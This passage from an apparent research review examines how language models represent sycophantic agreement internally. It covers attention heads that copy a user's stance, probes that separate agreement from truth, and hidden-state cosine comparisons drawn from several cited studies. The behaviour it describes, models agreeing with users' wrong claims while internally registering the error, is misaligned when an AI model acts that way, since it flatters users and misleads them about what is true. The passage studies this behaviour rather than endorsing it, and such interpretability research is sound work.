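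A control supports this interpretation. The researchers swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter without introducing an opinion. In this case, replacing the state had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model began to retrieve its answer. The earlier effect, between layers 12 and 16, was therefore specific to the opinion.

The experiment shows the mechanism described earlier, in which attention copies a stance to the position where the model uses it. This result doesn't refute premise 3 for the final layer, because the opinion affects the next token here.

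A small group of attention heads (separate units within an attention block) did most of this copying. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so they weren't simply copying a letter. Four of the ten were the same when the user only expressed doubt by asking "Are you sure?" Several of the other heads encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. The model therefore processes a user's doubt about its answer and a user's endorsement of another answer through partly different mechanisms, not through one mechanism with its sign reversed.

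The direction for agreement also depends on what the model is agreeing with. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) computed a contrast between agreement and disagreement on contested opinions, where neither side is factually correct. Its cosine with a direction for factual correctness was always between −0.14 and 0.14, so a probe for truth is unlikely to work as a probe for agreement with opinions. But both vectors are contrasts, so their low cosine doesn't show how close the hidden states for agreement are to those for disagreement.

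For factual claims, agreement is much more closely connected with truth. Pandey took the difference between hidden states for prompts in which the user was wrong and prompts in which the user was right. This difference had cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 with the difference between false and true statements, and many of the same attention heads contributed to both. When Pandey disabled the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging isolated statements only went from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help keep the model from agreeing with wrong opinions. But the model already rejected most wrong opinions before the intervention, so the difference between the prompts may partly reflect that it was about to correct the user.

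### A comparison with correct and incorrect answers

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, directly measured the cosine similarity between hidden states for opposed versions of the same text. This kind of measurement is missing for agreement and disagreement. Marín added one correct and one incorrect answer in turn to each of 300 questions, such as "911" and "999" for the US emergency number, and compared the hidden states at the last token.

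| Model | Lowest cosine between hidden states | Cosine between displacements, halfway through | Best probe accuracy | Probe accuracy, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.49 | 0.69 | 85% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 82% | 75% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 79% | 72% |

A displacement is the hidden state after an answer minus the state after the question alone. In the middle layers of the two larger models, displacements for correct and incorrect answers had cosines of about 0.62 to 0.69. They also had almost the same length, so the distance between the two answers' states was about 0.8 times the length of either displacement. The states after the answers had lower cosines, of about 0.5. Subtracting the question's state raised the cosine, presumably because both answers change that state in similar ways.

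In LLaMA-2 13B, the cosine between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers rose again to 0.94 at the final layer. This would happen if the model grouped hidden states by next word, because much the same text can follow either kind of answer. But late hidden states often have high cosines with each other whatever the text, and Marín does not report a baseline for unrelated pairs. The probe was still 76% accurate at the final layer, so the two kinds of answer remained distinguishable despite the high cosine.

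Correctness also explains only part of the difference in the middle layers. Marín included neutral questions, where choosing between the two answers required no factual knowledge. In LLaMA-2, the cosine between the two answers' hidden states fell as low as 0.59 for neutral questions and 0.49 for factual ones. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from reading two different answers, whether or not one is false.

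Marín also tested Qwen2 1.5B, which seems to support the strongest form of the claim about opposites. The cosine similarity between correct and incorrect answers exceeded 0.99 at every layer, and the probe did no better than guessing. Qwen's hidden states also gave the correct and incorrect tokens equal scores on average, whichever answer the model had just processed. Marín suggests that models below a certain size may lack the relevant mechanism, but StableLM-2 is barely larger and didn't behave this way. The probe result for Qwen also comes from the only layer with valid data.

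A fault in how the analysis handled tokens, such as comparing a token with itself, could produce the same pattern. The LLaMA-2 result is similarly odd, with a cosine of 0.99 even at the embedding layer. The hidden state there is just the embedding of the last token, so two different answers should normally give clearly different vectors, though many pairs may have ended in the same token. The Qwen result is therefore weak evidence that a trained model's hidden states don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

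### Grouping by the expected word

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that contrast vectors built to predict "Yes" in Llama 2 13B resembled one another whatever their content, most clearly in the middle layers. Together with the high final-layer cosine similarity between correct and incorrect answers, this is the best support here for the idea that hidden states group by next word. It also means that if most agreeing replies in a dataset begin with "Yes", a direction measured just before the reply may mainly detect that word.

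The clearest evidence that models distinguish agreement from disagreement comes from hidden states at the end of the reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the two almost perfectly there, even though the next token hardly depends on whether the reply agreed. In later layers at the same position, they also separated genuine from sycophantic agreement, although both kinds of reply repeat the user's answer. The confusion matrix for layers 65 to 80 of Llama 3.3 70B gives an accuracy of 93% for these two kinds, so the distinction is still present close to the output.

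Whether next-token training produced this separation is less certain, because all five models in that study had also received instruction tuning, which can directly reward or discourage agreement with users. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, before instruction tuning, Pandey found that seven of the 15 attention heads that responded most to a user's wrong opinion were also among the 15 that responded most to false statements, about ten times the number expected by chance. This overlap suggests that the base model already processed the two kinds of error in related ways, but it doesn't show how far apart the model's representations of agreement and disagreement were.
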